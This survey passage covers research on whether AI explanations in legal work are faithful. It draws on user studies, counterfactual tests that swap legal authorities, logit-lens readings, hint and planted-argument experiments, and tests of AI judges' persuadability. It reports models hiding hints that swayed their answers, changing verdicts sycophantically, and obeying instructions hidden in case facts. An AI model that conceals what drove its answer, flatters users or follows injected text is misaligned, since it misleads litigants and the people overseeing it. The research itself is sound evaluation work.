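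In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people check eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as its construction used. For each claim, participants saw an AI verdict of true or false, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open on the same screen. One group saw only this. Another also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The AI was right on half of the claims. Participants could either use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

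| What the AI added to the documents | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

People in all three groups were much more likely to use a correct verdict than an incorrect one. Written explanations made no significant difference to this, although people rated them as more helpful. Participants without a written explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups), so some of those who had one seem to have treated it as a substitute for the evidence.

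In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 Chinese medical students choose drugs for 15 patients with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. Some students saw only its recommendation, while others also read its reasons, but none had documents to check. For a man with a past heart attack and high blood fats, the explanation compared his test results with recommended levels to support a particular drug. It sounded like a textbook but cited no source that a student could open.

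Explanations raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Overall, accuracy rose by about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9), but only because the AI was right 73% of the time. Explanations also made students more confident when the AI's advice was wrong.

Showing the AI's uncertainty did not help students resist explanations of wrong advice. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw two with probabilities such as 70% and 30%. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 3.1 points among students who saw one recommendation and by 6.6 points among those who saw two. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing argument removed the doubt that the probabilities should have raised.

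Together, these experiments suggest that persuasive prose does less harm when people can easily check the evidence. Their tasks, users and measures differed, so they are not a direct comparison. Everyone in the fact-checking experiment had access to the documents, so that experiment can't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have used without them.

How a tool presents its sources probably matters too. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the documents opened within the task, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies they cite, AI answers linked to outside pages, and people opened the links only 10% to 28% of the time. A legal tool that opens the right page of the file may therefore help users catch more errors than one that gives a correct citation and leaves them to find the page.

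Participants who had access to evidence were still not good judges of its quality. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants considered a document more reliable because it contained statistics. A lawyer would know to check who wrote a document, but someone without a lawyer might similarly trust an exhibit because it looks official.

### Which formats helped, and whom

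The best-supported format for legal work is a recommendation on a narrow question with a direct link to the page needed to answer it. This format made law students faster and more accurate, although the experiment did not test the link's effect separately. Highlighting helped law students find text faster, but there was no clear evidence that it helped people decide cases. One-sentence summaries had no measurable benefit. The clearest result for judges is that training led them to use AI more and to make more suitable requests.

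AI help can improve average performance while harming the most capable users. In the Minnesota study, revising with AI improved weak memos but worsened some strong ones. In the medical experiment, explanations helped overconfident students with little knowledge the most. Knowledgeable students who were suitably unsure gained only 3.6 points when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. A court should therefore test a tool separately with its experienced staff, who may be harmed more by a persuasive mistake than the students in most of these experiments were.

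### Wrong answers with real citations

Errors are probably hardest to catch when the quotes are real but the conclusion is wrong. For example, an assistant might correctly quote a payment date from a complaint and mark the requirement "Satisfied", even though a bank statement elsewhere in the file gives a different date. The user could verify the quote and still approve a defective claim.

Warren and colleagues came closest to testing whether explanations help users catch errors. When their AI was wrong, its explanation still gave reasons for the verdict and referred to the real documents. People accepted 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw this explanation and 35.5% when they saw no written explanation. That difference could be due to chance, but people accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts either way. The participants were members of the public checking general claims,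 not lawyers working on a case.

The default-judgment experiment must have included many such errors in a legal setting. The assistant alone was wrong on roughly 110 of 1,519 decisions, or about 7.4%. Its software had discarded any quote it could not find in the file, so the quotes beside those wrong recommendations did appear there. The researchers already have the data to count how many of the wrong recommendations students accepted, which would directly test whether students can catch a well-cited mistake.

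## Tests of whether stated reasons drive the answer

A user can compare a quote with the court file, but this doesn't show whether the quoted fact produced the answer. To find out, researchers change only the stated reason and run the system again. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that reason.

Suppose a tool answers that a debt claim is too late and gives the date of the last payment, March 2019, as the reason. A researcher can test this reason by changing the date to March 2025 throughout the file. If the tool still answers "too late", its answer did not depend on the date. Researchers can also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the lender's name. If the answer then changes, the explanation has omitted a cause.

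Researchers need to run both tests carefully. If the claim is also too late under a shorter limit in the contract, the answer should stay the same even when the date changes. If the researcher changes the date on one page but not on another, the tool may react to the contradiction. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores apply the same logic to copied passages. For written explanations, researchers can swap the legal authority instead.

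### Swapping the legal authority

In 2026, Sadhu and colleagues published a test of whether stated reasons drive the answers of seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and give a verdict. They then kept the facts the same and asked about a different authority.

In one example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. A model receives two prompts, one on whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and one on whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The facts clearly raise a privacy issue but don't obviously amount to inhuman treatment, so a model that applies the articles should answer "violation" for Article 8 and "no violation" for Article 3. A model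 that answers "violation" both times may be basing its answers on the staff's behaviour without applying the articles.

In the test on precedents, the model read an excerpt from a US decision and chose the missing holding from five options. The researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. Each comparison used about 30 cases per model.

| Source of the cases | What the researchers swapped | Verdicts or answers that changed |
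|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | The article of the Convention | 31.0% to 65.5% |
| US Supreme Court | The area of law the case might belong to | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| Non-disclosure agreements | The obligation the contract might contain | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| Excerpts from US decisions | The name of the cited precedent | 0.0% to 21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. This mostly shows that they followed instructions, since the prompt told them to name an authority and they usually began by restating the question. How often the verdict changed with the authority varied much more. Naming the correct authority is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depends on it.

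A larger model did not reliably do better. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the highest rate on the Supreme Court cases (76.7%) but an ordinary one on the European Court cases (40.0%). A model trained specifically for legal reasoning did not stand out overall either. In a separate test, the models often followed an instruction, hidden in the case facts, to give a particular verdict.

### What an unchanged verdict means

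These rates are not faithfulness scores out of 100, because the correct verdict can stay the same when the article changes. If police stop a driver for two minutes to check a licence, a model that applies both articles correctly will probably find no violation of either. In half of the European Court cases, the correct verdict under the original article was "no violation", so even a perfect model might change its verdict only about half the time.

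The rate for precedents may also be low because the text around the case name already shows which holding fits, so a lawyer could often choose correctly with the name blacked out. The result shows that the models seldom needed the name, but not that they ignored what the precedent had decided.

Sadhu and colleagues ran several checks on these problems. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed in the comparison of Article 8 with Article 3.

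| Model | Article swapped | Question reworded, same article | Article replaced with a placeholder | Article swapped, only cases whose true answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 13.8 | 43.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0 | 13.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 23.3 | 46.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7 | 14.8 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.7 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 43.3 |

Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. For every model, a new article altered verdicts more than twice as often, so the models were responding to more than the wording.

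The last column is the strongest evidence that the models often fail to apply the authority. In these cases the Court found a violation of exactly one of the two articles, so a model has to change its verdict to be right both times. A model that chose each verdict by coin toss would change it half the time, and no model did much better than that. The results were a little better on the Supreme Court cases (33.3% to 66.7%) and the non-disclosure agreements (50.0% to 66.7%, from only 10 to 12 documents per model).

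The test can't show why a model failed to change its verdict. The model may have ignored the article, which would make its explanation unfaithful. Or it may have applied the article but made a legal mistake, such as setting the threshold for inhuman treatment too low, in which case the explanation could be a faithful account of bad reasoning.

The placeholder check is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced the article with one that has no legal standing, to measure how much any change to the prompt affects the verdicts. For both Qwen models, this changed more verdicts than substituting a real article did, and Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not resolved this issue. Some of these changes may be correct, because nobody can violate an article that doesn't exist. A model that takes the article into account should therefore switch from "violation" to "no violation".

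With only thirty cases, the estimates are very uncertain. The 31.0% for Qwen3-14B has a 95% confidence interval from 13.8% to 48.3%, and most differences between the models could be due to chance. Six of the seven models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems. The results also don't cover authorities that a model cites without being told to.

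### Reading the verdict before the model writes it

Sadhu and colleagues also looked inside the models to see when each verdict formed. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next word. The researchers applied this conversion, a technique called the "logit lens", at the end of each sentence of the reasoning to estimate which verdict the model already favoured.

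For yes-or-no questions, the researchers compared the scores for YES and NO and counted a verdict as clear if its score was at least 1.5 times the other's. They treated the model's answer as settled at the earliest sentence after which the clear verdict never changed. In this invented example, the question is whether a contract requires the recipient to give notice before a court-ordered disclosure.

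| Sentence in the model's reasoning | YES | NO | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The question is whether the contract requires notice. | 0.30 | 0.36 | Unclear |
| 2. Clause 4 permits disclosures that a court orders. | 0.25 | 0.50 | NO |
| 3. It also tells the recipient to inform the owner beforehand. | 0.60 | 0.20 | YES |
| 4. This amounts to a duty to give notice. | 0.75 | 0.10 | YES |

The model commits to an answer at sentence 3. The European Court cases required a less direct method because models split "violation" into several word fragments. The researchers took the 200 most likely next words, counted those associated with each verdict, and corrected for how common such words were in general. The correction moved the point of commitment in 8 of 30 cases for one model, so the timing in any single case is uncertain.

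If a model settled on a verdict before it first mentioned the article, the article would look like an afterthought. The test never found this in the European Court cases, but it had almost no chance of doing so, because the models usually restated the article in their opening sentence and the researchers did not take their first reading until the end of a sentence. The result is therefore not evidence that the article caused the verdict.

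The researchers also counted how often a model named the authority again after committing itself. On the Supreme Court cases, Qwen3-14B always named it again, yet a new area of law changed only 30.0% of its verdicts. The model trained for legal reasoning never did, and 70.0% of its verdicts changed. Repeating the authority was therefore a poor sign here of whether the verdict depended on it. The researchers propose, but have not run, a more direct test that would alter the model's internal representation of the article partway through its reasoning.

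### Which facts move the verdict

A model can name the right law and still rely on the wrong facts. Sadhu and colleagues describe FACET, a 2026 working paper by Jambula that changes the facts of US tort cases (civil claims for harm) and checks whether the factors a model gives as reasons change accordingly. Moderately typical factors did, but the most typical ones did not, possibly because models routinely mention textbook factors whether or not they affected the answer.

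Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, measured the influence of facts without relying on the model's own account. For each case, they took ten phrases that senior lawyers had chosen and masked every combination of them, which gives 1,024 versions (2¹⁰). They recorded how strongly the model favoured the judgment in each version and used the scores to calculate the effect of single phrases and groups. For two phrases A and B, the basic calculation of their joint effect is:

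```
joint effect = score(A and B) − score(A only) − score(B only) + score(neither)
```

If the four scores are 5, 2, 1 and 0, the joint effect is 2, meaning the phrases together add 2 points beyond what they add separately. The full method also includes effects that apply when any one phrase in a group is present.

Legal experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases are misleading ones, such as those that describe another person's crime. In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text, correctly judged that Andy had committed assault. But "with a shovel" raised the score for this judgment by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04, although both phrases concern Bob. Patterns that the researchers considered reliable accounted for only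 41.5% of the total strength of the effects. Across four models and five sets of cases, more than half of the patterns were unreliable.

These figures depend on several debatable choices. With enough terms, such a formula can match any set of 1,024 scores exactly, so a perfect fit doesn't prove that the model reasons this way. The researchers therefore also rely on the finding that a few terms account for most of the effect. A forbidden phrase can also provide useful context. For example, a reader has to know about the shovel to understand that Bob caused the death. All four models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

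Another of their examples is easier to interpret. Two men with a knife robbed Andy on his way home. SaulLM-7B answered "robbery" when the text described Andy as a judge, but "not mentioned" when it described him as a volunteer. The model still answered "robbery" when he was a lawyer or a police officer, but not when he was a programmer. The victim's job has no bearing on whether this was robbery. Yet more than 80% of the pattern strength in this case counted as reliable, so one irrelevant detail can change an answer that rests mostly on relevant facts.

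Chen and colleagues found bad grounds for verdicts, but they did not test whether the models' explanations were faithful, because they did not compare these patterns with explanations the models wrote. An explanation of the robbery verdict would be unfaithful if it left out the victim's job, because the job helped determine the answer.

### How easily AI judges change their minds

Stronger AI advocates tend to beat weaker ones in close appeals, which is not in itself a fault, because legal arguments are supposed to influence a judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, also tested whether the AI judges responded to things that should not matter. They used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.

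They measured persuadability by how far the advocates' win rates departed from an even split. In the formula, *m₁* and *m₂* are the numbers of wins for two advocates and *n* is the number of contests between them:

```
persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / (2n)
```

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is 0.25. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored their arguments would score about 0. The table covers five of the 20 set-ups. It shows the corresponding average win rate for the more successful advocate in each pairing and the results of three other tests, all as percentages.

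| AI judge | Average win rate of the more successful advocate | Result changed when the order of the parties was reversed | Changed its view after an argument for the other side | Changed its view when also shown its earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 61 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 60 | 18 | 11 | 55 |
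| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 70 | 26 | 93 | 69 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59 | 58 | 82 | 77 |

GPT-5-nano had one of the lowest persuadability scores, probably because it could not distinguish the better argument from the worse one. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed 58% of its results, and a single one-sided argument usually changed its answer. By contrast, the larger commercial models seem to have resisted the better advocate partly because they had reached an answer of their own.

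The order of the arguments has no legal significance, so it should not change the result. However, some of the reversals are ordinary randomness. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Its 11% reversal rate is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in only about 3% to 6% of cases. Its 18% reversal rate is well above that range. These estimates assume that adding arguments doesn't make the models less consistent.

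Claude also changed its answer far more often when the researchers presented the argument as a reply to that answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A lawyer may therefore change such a tool's answer more easily by replying with an argument than by including the same argument in the first question.

The substance of the arguments did matter. When two copies of the same advocate competed and only one had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, the one with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin. But the AI judges may also have responded to qualities that people value less. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are not a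 firm standard.

Suttle and Lillis did not analyse the judges' written reasons, although they noticed that the winner named at the end occasionally contradicted the reasoning before it. If order affected a verdict but the reasons discussed only law and facts, they would omit one cause of the verdict. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports that the researchers want evaluations of legal AI tools to measure and disclose persuadability. A court could also run each case in both orders and flag any in which the result changes.

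### Hidden hints in chains of thought

General tests of chain of thought often include a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method predicted this rate better than model size. Automatic methods of identifying acknowledgements can produce rates that differ by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same outputs, so small differences between models mean little.

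Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. A legal tool that displays only the final answer could therefore hide an influence that the reasoning disclosed. Developers could keep the full reasoning for auditors even if most users never read it.

Commercial models from late 2025 also left out hints. Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, and they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures can't be compared directly with Young's, which cover only answers that the hint changed, because they include trials in which the model ignored the hint and had no need to mention it.

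Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they reported hints. Instructing them to report any hints raised the rate to 100%, but they then also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. An instruction to disclose every influence could similarly make a legal explanation list influences that did not exist. When Mehta asked the models afterwards, they nearly always said they had noticed the hint, but the question itself suggested that there might have been one, which weakens this evidence.

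### Planting a different argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, changed the reasoning itself. They inserted a plausible but flawed argument for a different answer at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. They counted the reasoning as faithful only if all of these conditions held:

- In the original output, the reasoning and the answer agree, or the model explains why it changed position.
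- The same is true of the output after the researchers planted the argument.
- The planted argument changed the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

Twelve open models failed this test in 49.7% of outputs, mostly because their reasoning and answers did not agree. For example, a model might continue the planted argument and then return to its original answer without explaining why. The 7,186 questions included 1,082 multiple-choice questions about law, and the models failed less often on these than on mathematics and programming questions. One likely reason is that legal questions often have a reasonable argument on each side, so a model can follow the planted argument to a coherent conclusion.

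A high score does not always make a model better for a court. A model can pass by following a flawed argument to the wrong verdict, because its reasoning did determine its answer. Under the published formula, a model that points out the flaw and keeps its original answer fails the third condition, although a careful judge would do the same. The test therefore partly rewards models whose answers are easy to change. Han and colleagues also found that accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness, so developers can't use one score in place of the other.

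Models are also unreliable when asked which evidence mattered. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B several documents and asked which one, if removed, would change its decision most. The researchers then removed each document in turn and measured the effect. The model had named the right document in only 26% of 200 questions. This was not a legal test, but a lawyer might well ask a tool which exhibit was decisive. Software that reruns the case with each exhibit removed in turn would give better evidence than the model's own answer.

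### Predicting behaviour from imperfect explanations

Defenders of written explanations reply that an explanation can be useful without being completely faithful, because it may still help people predict what the system will do in other cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supports this, although it tested predictions made by a second model rather than by people.

A benefits agency could apply the same idea. Suppose its tool recommends denying a claim, and the stated reason is that no doctor has linked the illness to military service. Staff who read this would predict that a doctor's letter making the link would change the recommendation. The agency could add such letters to a few hundred past files, rerun the tool and count how often the prediction was right. It could compare this accuracy with that of staff who had not read the explanations. If the readers did better, the explanations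 contain information about how the tool decides.

Some kinds of unfaithfulness do less harm than others. Barez and colleagues describe chains of thought in which a model makes an arithmetic mistake and later uses the correct figure without saying so. A reader can spot the inconsistency, and the answer may still be right. They treat an unmentioned shortcut as an omission, so the explanation remains useful if someone validates it. The worst case is when a bias drives the answer but the explanation gives a different reason, which misleads the reader. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and they recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

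Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people detect unsafe behaviour even if it isn't fully faithful to the model's internal computation. In a legal tool, for example, reasoning that sometimes mentions a claimant's nationality could alert an auditor to a problem, even if nationality also influences answers where the reasoning doesn't mention it. The auditor could then change the nationality in other files and measure the effect on the tool's answers.

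The reply gives a convincing reason to keep explanations and test them, but users are least likely to test an influence that the explanation never mentions. In the robbery case, a reader whose explanation mentioned only the knife and the stolen belongings would wrongly predict the same verdict for a volunteer as for a judge. An agency therefore also needs to vary details such as names, occupations and the order of the parties, whether or not the explanations mention them.

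## Legal arguments on whether explanations must be faithful

Researchers can sometimes show that a tool's stated reason did not produce its answer. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that a legal decision needs only sound public reasons, whatever happened inside the machine. Others say that people can't properly challenge a decision unless they know its real grounds. A third group argues that courts and agencies should avoid the problem by using only models simple enough for people to read.

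### Why sound reasons might be enough

In *Transparency versus explanation*, the sociologist Esposito (2021) distinguishes transparency from explanation, which people often conflate. Transparency means disclosing how a machine works, while an explanation is a new statement that helps a particular listener make sense of a decision. People explain their decisions without describing their neurons or even their train of thought, and Esposito wants machines to do the same. A claimant, a judge and an engineer would each get an answer to their own question, and none of these answers would need to describe the computation.

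Law is probably the best case for this view. Esposito quotes the legal theorists Damiano Canale and Giovanni Tuzet, who say that a court's reasons are the legal grounds that justify its decision, rather than a psychological account of how the judge reached it. A court of appeal reads the judgment to decide whether those grounds are sound, regardless of which conclusion the judge thought of first.

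*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, in Internet Policy Review, applies the argument to government agencies. It argues that if an AI system can give reasons as good as an official's, it doesn't matter that those reasons motivated nobody. The official's motives are also hidden, and may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) recount in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that John Zerilli and colleagues therefore consider it a double standard to demand more of machines.

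A related argument is that a description of the mechanism, such as a list of model weights, isn't a legal reason. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, makes this point but concludes only that transparency is not sufficient, and allows that it may still be necessary. That seems right, because the argument shows that a decision needs a legal justification but doesn't rule out that it also needs a faithful explanation.

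In Esposito's view, legal arguments usually leave room for more than one reasonable reading, which lets the losing party contest the decision. She expected algorithms to explain too much and too precisely, in a series of formal steps. A reader could find an error in a step but would have no interpretation to dispute, because the machine would not have made one.

Part of this objection no longer holds, because language models now write prose as open to interpretation as any lawyer's. Even with a rule engine, people can dispute how the programmers interpreted the law. But Esposito also says that it makes no sense to ask what an algorithm meant, and that problem remains. A model asked to clarify an unclear sentence will write another sentence, which may be no more connected to whatever produced the answer than the first was.

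### Challenging the wrong ground

The main argument for faithfulness starts from the fact that people act on explanations. In an invented example, an agency's tool rejects a woman's claim for an industrial illness, and the stated reason is that no doctor has linked the illness to her work. She then gets a specialist's letter making that link. If the stated reason was the real one, the tool should now change its answer.

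Suppose instead that the tool's result depended on a two-year gap in her employment record. The letter doesn't change the result, and the tool now gives the reason that the specialist saw her only once. She could answer each new reason without ever learning about the gap, which she could have explained in one sentence by saying that she was caring for her father.

Metikoš and van Domselaar describe the same danger in court, where litigants might concentrate on factors that hardly affected the result. They also mention the "Rashomon effect", in which several plausible explanations fit the same opaque model but contradict each other. An agency could then pick the explanation that is easiest to defend. In the worst case, a system that profiles people by ethnicity could come with an explanation that shows no bias.

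Branting treats this as a possible problem of due process, the US guarantee of fair procedure, and gives the approximation method LIME as an example. He makes the point in one sentence and cites no court ruling, so it is a warning rather than settled law. He also cites researchers who took another view and used after-the-fact explanations for an opaque model that divided marital assets.

How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends partly on the purpose of a right to contest. Metikoš and van Domselaar compare several theories of fair procedure, which give different answers.

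- **Cost.** The legal scholar Richard Posner held that legal procedures should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the system. On this view, faithful explanations are worth paying for only if they correct enough errors. A court might provide them in a case that will set a precedent but not for a minor traffic offence.
- **Correct outcomes.** For the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a person is entitled to win if the law is on their side, even if society loses by it. An unfaithful explanation is then a serious defect, because it can leave the real error in place. Dworkin did not think, however, that people have a right to the most accurate procedure possible, whatever it costs.
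- **Dignity.** A hearing also shows respect for litigants as people who can reason and answer for themselves. If participation is what matters, a plausible approximation might be enough, as long as it gives them reasons they can debate.

Of these arguments, only the dignity argument might excuse unfaithfulness in principle, and it is weaker than it looks, because someone invited to debate a reason that played no part in a decision is not really taking part in that decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar also warn that such a hearing could lend legitimacy to a faulty system. They favour a fourth theory, which judges procedures by how institutions treat people and whether those people can contest a decision in practice.

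Critics reply that faithful explanations would not help most people. Few litigants or lawyers can audit a machine-learning model, so some scholars call the right to an explanation a "transparency fallacy". This is a good objection to giving someone a list of model weights, but it is weaker when the actual reason for the decision is something ordinary, such as a gap in an employment record, which anyone can understand and answer.

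### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that courts should predict whether someone will reoffend using models that people can interpret directly. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that she considers "explanation" the wrong word for what methods like LIME produce and prefers "approximation". If the model is a short set of rules, an agency can show people the rules themselves instead of a separate explanation that might misdescribe them.

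The usual objection is that simpler models are less accurate. Rudin replies that for predicting reoffending they can be just as accurate, though they may cost more to develop. Even where they are less accurate, they could still lead to fewer wrong decisions if people can correct more of their errors:

```
errors left = error rate × (1 − share of errors that people correct)
```

Suppose an opaque tool is wrong in 4% of cases and its explanations help people correct a fifth of those errors. That leaves 3.2% of cases wrong (4% × 0.8). A readable tool is wrong in 5% of cases, but people correct half of its errors, which leaves 2.5% (5% × 0.5). If the opaque tool's error rate fell to 3%, it would leave 2.4%, slightly less than the readable tool. The figures are invented, and the formula ignores right answers that people wrongly overturn, but it shows why accuracy alone doesn't determine which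 tool leaves fewer errors.

Esposito mentions the philosopher Scott Robbins's objection that if people already know which considerations should decide a case, and can check that a model used them, they don't need machine learning. This is a difficulty for a tool that predicts reoffending, because the useful patterns may be ones nobody has thought of. It is less of a problem in much legal work, because the law already lists the considerations. For the Default Assistant, for instance, a person had already written the list of requirements, and the tool uses a language model to find the relevant dates and amounts in a long file.

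Rudin's proposal is also hardest to apply when a model has to read the case file. A model that predicts reoffending can work from a few facts entered in a form, but a short set of rules cannot process 55 pages of court documents. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that requiring interpretable models might exclude language models from legal proceedings altogether. A two-stage model is a compromise, because people can read only the rules in its second stage. Even a system made entirely of rules becomes hard to interpret if its decision tree is large enough.

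### What supports a judge's written reasons

The comparison with judges is the strongest argument for accepting unfaithful explanations. Judges may well reach a conclusion first and write the reasons later, and nobody can see what led them to it. But the legal system gives their written reasons practical consequences.

On appeal, a higher court can set aside a decision if the stated reasons are bad, and someone then has to decide the case on better grounds. Anyone who finds a bad reason in a tool's explanation can reject that answer, but this doesn't change the tool, which will probably treat the next similar case the same way, perhaps with a more convincing reason.

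Precedent makes written reasons matter in later cases. If a court rules that a two-line email is enough to prove that a debtor agreed to a debt, the next creditor can quote the ruling, and the court has to follow it or explain why the new case is different. A tool's explanation does not commit the tool to do the same in later cases. In the tests that swapped one legal authority for another, naming the right authority was weak evidence that a model's verdict depended on it.

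Judges also take personal responsibility for what they sign. The two US federal judges who withdrew AI-assisted orders in 2025 had to account for them to a senator. A tool has no reputation to lose, so only the people who build, buy or use it can be responsible for what it writes.

These safeguards may also influence the decision itself. A judge who tries to write a ruling for the landlord and can't find a convincing reason may decide for the tenant instead, especially if a higher court is likely to read the result. Esposito's claim that people usually produce explanations after the fact, without affecting the decision, is therefore too strong for judges.

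A tool's explanation has none of these supports by itself, but an institution can supply some of them. It can let people appeal to an official who has not seen the tool's answer, keep past explanations so that auditors can check them for inconsistencies, and name someone who is accountable for errors. These measures do not make an explanation faithful, but they limit the damage if it is not.

Two other differences count against treating tools like judges. First, as Metikoš and van Domselaar note, a judge's errors affect that judge's cases, while an error in a widely used tool affects many litigants at once. Second, tools are much easier to test. An agency can rerun a thousand files overnight with only the claimants' occupations changed, whereas a judge asked to decide the same case again would remember it. We accept hidden motives in judges partly because we have no way of uncovering them,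 which is a poor excuse for not testing software.

### When a person writes the decision

Most courts that use AI want it to assist judges, not replace them. If a tool makes the decision alone, the person affected can contest only the tool's reasons, and can't do that if its explanation misstates them. If a judge weighs the evidence and writes the decision, the litigant can contest the judge's reasons, so the tool's explanation mainly has to help the judge verify the answer, for example by quoting the right page of the file.

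This works only if the judge does the weighing. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that fabrication and overreliance make each other worse. Fluent text can conceal a model's fabrications, and it discourages lawyers from questioning them. Human oversight could then become a formality. A judge who signs a tool's draft after a quick read has adopted its conclusion without knowing the real grounds for it.

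A factor that a tool's explanation leaves out can also influence the decisions of careful judges, especially in close cases. Suppose the medical evidence in a benefits claim could reasonably support either decision. A tool recommends refusal because of the claimant's postcode, but its explanation mentions only the weaknesses in the medical evidence. The official checks these weaknesses, finds they are real and writes a sound refusal. If the claimant had lived elsewhere, the tool would have pointed to the strengths of the evidence, and the official might have written an equally sound approval.

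Every sentence in that refusal could be true and legally relevant, so nobody could find the problem by reading it. This is the best reason to care about faithfulness even when a person writes the decision. Good reasons show that the law permits a result, but in a close case the law may also permit the opposite result. Only a comparison across many cases would show that postcodes were changing the outcome of close cases.

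The need for faithfulness therefore changes when a tool only advises the judge. The litigant mostly needs the judge's real reasons, while the institution needs evidence of what drives the tool. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish general explanations, which describe how a system works or performs overall, from specific explanations, which cover a single output. Users of ADELE, a pilot system that predicts case outcomes for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, get only a general explanation. Brazil's INACIA, which assesses whether cases are grounded in law, by contrast gives reasons for each case.

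Metikoš and van Domselaar expect specific explanations to be more useful to litigants than general ones, and they are probably right for most disputes. But a claimant would learn more about a hidden bias from a general statement, such as "changing the postcode altered 4% of recommendations", than from any account of her own case.

### What EU data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". However,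 the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had described to her, the company had to explain how it had reached the real result. The explanation is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do fully without understanding the reasons for it.

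The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that the company could meet the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation can also be tested, because someone with access to the system can change the data and see whether the result changes as described.

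The GDPR therefore requires an explanation that is both faithful and understandable. The explanation may simplify the decision process, but it must describe the process the company used. On this reading, an agency that automated its refusals could not rely on a persuasive rationale that a language model wrote afterwards, unless the rationale matched the actual grounds for the refusal.

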